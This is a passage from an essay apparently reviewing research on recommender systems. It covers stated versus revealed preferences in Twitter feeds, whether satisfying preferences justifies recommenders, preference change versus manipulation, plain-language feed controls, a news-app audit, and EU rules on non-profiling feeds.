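Users rated tweets from Twitter's personalised feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those from the chronological feed, and they rated the personalised feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own tests had found that the personalised feed made people spend more time on the service, so on politics, what people said they wanted conflicted with what they did.

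The personalised feed's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations). Reading them made people feel worse about those opponents.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by stated preference. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's personalised feed. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore show them more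 of what they already believe.

A small change seemed to avoid this problem. When tweets were tied, the researchers chose those less hostile towards opponents instead of choosing at random. Suppose Anna wants eight of her 20 tweets, is indifferent to seven and rejects five. Her ten-tweet feed includes all eight she wants, and the rule only decides which two of the seven fill the remaining places. The rule never overrode a stated preference, and it greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

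The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of them. With a larger pool, a stated-preference feed might include civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have kept using it or what they would have wanted after a month.

### Can satisfying preferences justify a recommender?

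Both studies are about which evidence best reveals what people want. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue against the usual justification for recommenders, which is that they estimate people's preferences and make people better off by satisfying them. Khosrowi and Beck call this justification defective because researchers have no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and rely instead on outdated economic theories that, they say, decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted.

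The justification works only if Anna's choices reveal her preferences and satisfying those preferences is good for her. The crisps are a counterexample to the first requirement, and poker gives us reason to doubt the second. If the service's recommendations created her love of poker, her enjoyment is weak evidence that they were good for her, because successful recommendations of almost anything would have produced similar enjoyment.

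Defenders can reply that a recommender doesn't need a complete theory of welfare to be useful. Something has to put 100 million tracks in order, and a chart or an editor's list also relies on assumptions about what is good for listeners. On this view, the test is whether people do better with the recommender than with the alternatives, judged by several measures with different weaknesses. Wayfair's customers, for example, returned fewer products when they saw personalised lists. This reply is persuasive for furniture, but less so when the recommender may have shaped the tastes people use to judge it.

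Researchers can also try to supply the missing theory. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) does so for suggestions of what to do and where to go. It defines a person's welfare as net utility and proposes two welfare criteria that a system can check before it makes a suggestion. Collaborative filtering would treat two people who visit the same places as similar, even if one dislikes travelling much more than the other. A jazz club an hour away might be a good suggestion for only one of them.

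An explicit definition gives critics something to dispute, but designers still have to choose it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) makes a similar point about social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. A formula can add up users' preferences, but someone has to decide what users vote on. Khosrowi and Beck's criticism therefore gives companies a reason to defend their measures of benefit openly, though it doesn't show that people would be better off without recommenders.

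### Education or manipulation?

If Anna had come to love flamenco instead of poker, many people would call the change education. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) argues that recommenders can influence who people are as well as what they do. The company running the recommender may not have intended this. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes changes in preference as an externality, or side effect, of systems that change behaviour. Possible tests of whether a change is legitimate are whether the person consented to it, can reverse it and later endorses it.

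Consent works best when it is specific. Participants in two of the music studies chose which genre to explore, so they had agreed to the kind of change that followed. Someone who only accepts a website's terms of service has not agreed to develop an interest in poker. But requiring consent to every change would exclude much ordinary education. Someone who has never heard flamenco can't know what she is agreeing to, yet nobody would call it manipulation if a friend played it to her unasked.

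Whether a change in someone's preferences can be reversed is a poor test of whether the change is legitimate. A listener who has learned to follow flamenco's rhythms may never unlearn them, and has no reason to want to. A gambling craze can be ruinous even if it passes within a month. Reversibility is more useful for deciding how cautious a service should be, since the service can experiment more freely if the effects of a mistake wear off.

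One way to judge the change is by later endorsement, meaning whether Anna is glad of it afterwards. But the recommendations that gave her a taste for poker may also have changed the standards by which she judges it. Using her original standards instead would count good but unexpected changes against the system. The "safe shifts" in Carroll and colleagues' method have the same problem.

In a stricter test, she would learn how the change came about. Suppose she finds out that the service chose poker because poker fans return most often, and showed it late at night when she found it hardest to stop. If she is still glad after a few weeks without the recommendations, her endorsement is much better evidence. It still isn't proof, because people can talk themselves into approving of a habit.

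None of these tests directly examines how the service produced the change. A good music teacher helps a pupil hear more in a piece and judge it for herself. The poker service relied on reaching Anna late at night, when her judgement was weakest, and that would be a reason to object even if she ended up happy.

### Instructions in the user's own words

Consent can be more specific if people can tell a recommender what they want, as MovieLens users could with Movie Tuner. According to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026), Facebook launched a control on 13 October 2026 that lets users add or remove topics from the interests the system has inferred, or type a plain-language request to a chatbot. If they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. Changes take effect immediately in the main feed and Reels.

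Other services offer similar controls. Spotify lets listeners edit their taste profile. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes another on Threads, the company's network for short posts. People write "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of. The request changes their feed for three days, and others can repost it to apply it to their own feeds.

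These controls mainly fit the view that better predictions serve people better, because a request can reveal an interest that would take weeks to infer from clicks. They also help someone who thinks a service has changed her taste for the worse, since she can tell it to stop. They do little for a listener with narrow taste who doesn't know what else to ask for.

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with later behaviour. Meta combines written instructions with its existing signals, so the effect of the instructions may fade. In an invented example, Anna asks for no more poker videos, and the service lowers poker's ranking score by 2. Each poker video she then watches to the end raises the score by 0.25, so after eight videos her instruction no longer has any effect.

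If her lapses are impulsive, they are what she wanted help with. But she may have changed her mind, and a forgotten instruction can become as outdated as Fred's old ratings of zombie films. Trattner proposes that a pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, while a milder "show less" could keep adapting. He also wants people to be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and to know what will replace it. To check these controls, he suggests testing whether removed topics come back early and whether "show less" makes a topic rarer than it would otherwise have been.

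### Stated interests and clicks

Users' instructions to a system can differ from their behaviour. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, published in October 2026, Park (2026) audited a mobile news app from January to June 2026. For 77% of the 698 users with both a profile and recorded clicks, the category they clicked most was one of their stated interests. The rate was still 62% when Park shuffled the lists of interests between users, so the 77% is only weak evidence that people's clicks follow their own stated interests.

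Stated interests were a poorer guide to the rest of people's reading. Park compared each person's stated interests with their three most-clicked categories and measured overlap as Chaney and colleagues did, dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the shuffled lists.

Most clicks couldn't be traced to the app's personalised recommendations. Of the clicks Park could check against that day's recommended list, 11% were on listed articles, compared with 9% expected by chance. About 65% of all clicks came through headline sections. A gap between people's interests and their clicks may therefore not be caused by the recommender.

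The gap also doesn't show which preference is the better guide. Someone who lists science as an interest but clicks on crime may be giving in to impulse, or she may have listed science because she thought she ought to. Some of the gap comes from sparse data, since the users whose clicks differed most from their stated interests had a median of only two clicks. The app also kept only the latest version of each profile, so some people may have edited their interests to match what they read.

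### Deliberate variety and feeds without profiling

Some people worry that accurate predictions keep taste narrow, and one remedy is to vary recommendations deliberately. In Spotify's podcast test, people discovered more unfamiliar shows, which suggests that variety can at least change what people try. Deciding what to include is harder. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* notes that studies have shown recommenders amplifying some genres and creators over others, but haven't established what appropriate curation would be.

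A public broadcaster can cite its remit to justify offering opera to a jazz fan, but a commercial service has no such remit. The commercial service has a stronger case for offering variety if Anna has asked for it, or if an unusual song would help her discover what she already likes, as in Della Lena and colleagues' model. It could also follow the tie-breaking rule from the Twitter study and use variety only to choose between items she would be equally happy to see.

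People who fear that a system will learn to change what they want may prefer a feed that doesn't use their personal data. As Trattner explains, Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to provide a version of every recommender that works without profiling. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes an option to see non-personalised content from accounts that a person follows. Article 27 of the Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them.

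Neither article gives people a general right to reset their recommendations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent resets and feedback controls with lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

Earlier recommendations can still influence a feed that doesn't use profiling. Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts that a personalised feed has shown them, and those accounts' posts then appear in their chronological feed. Switching to a chronological feed also has mixed benefits. Participants in the Twitter study preferred the chronological feed's political tweets but liked its tweets slightly less overall. A 2023 study by Andrew Guess and others found that Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political sides over periods of up to three months.

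Trattner warns that better controls can't replace safe defaults, because some people never open the settings. For them, the company decides which of their preferences the system serves.
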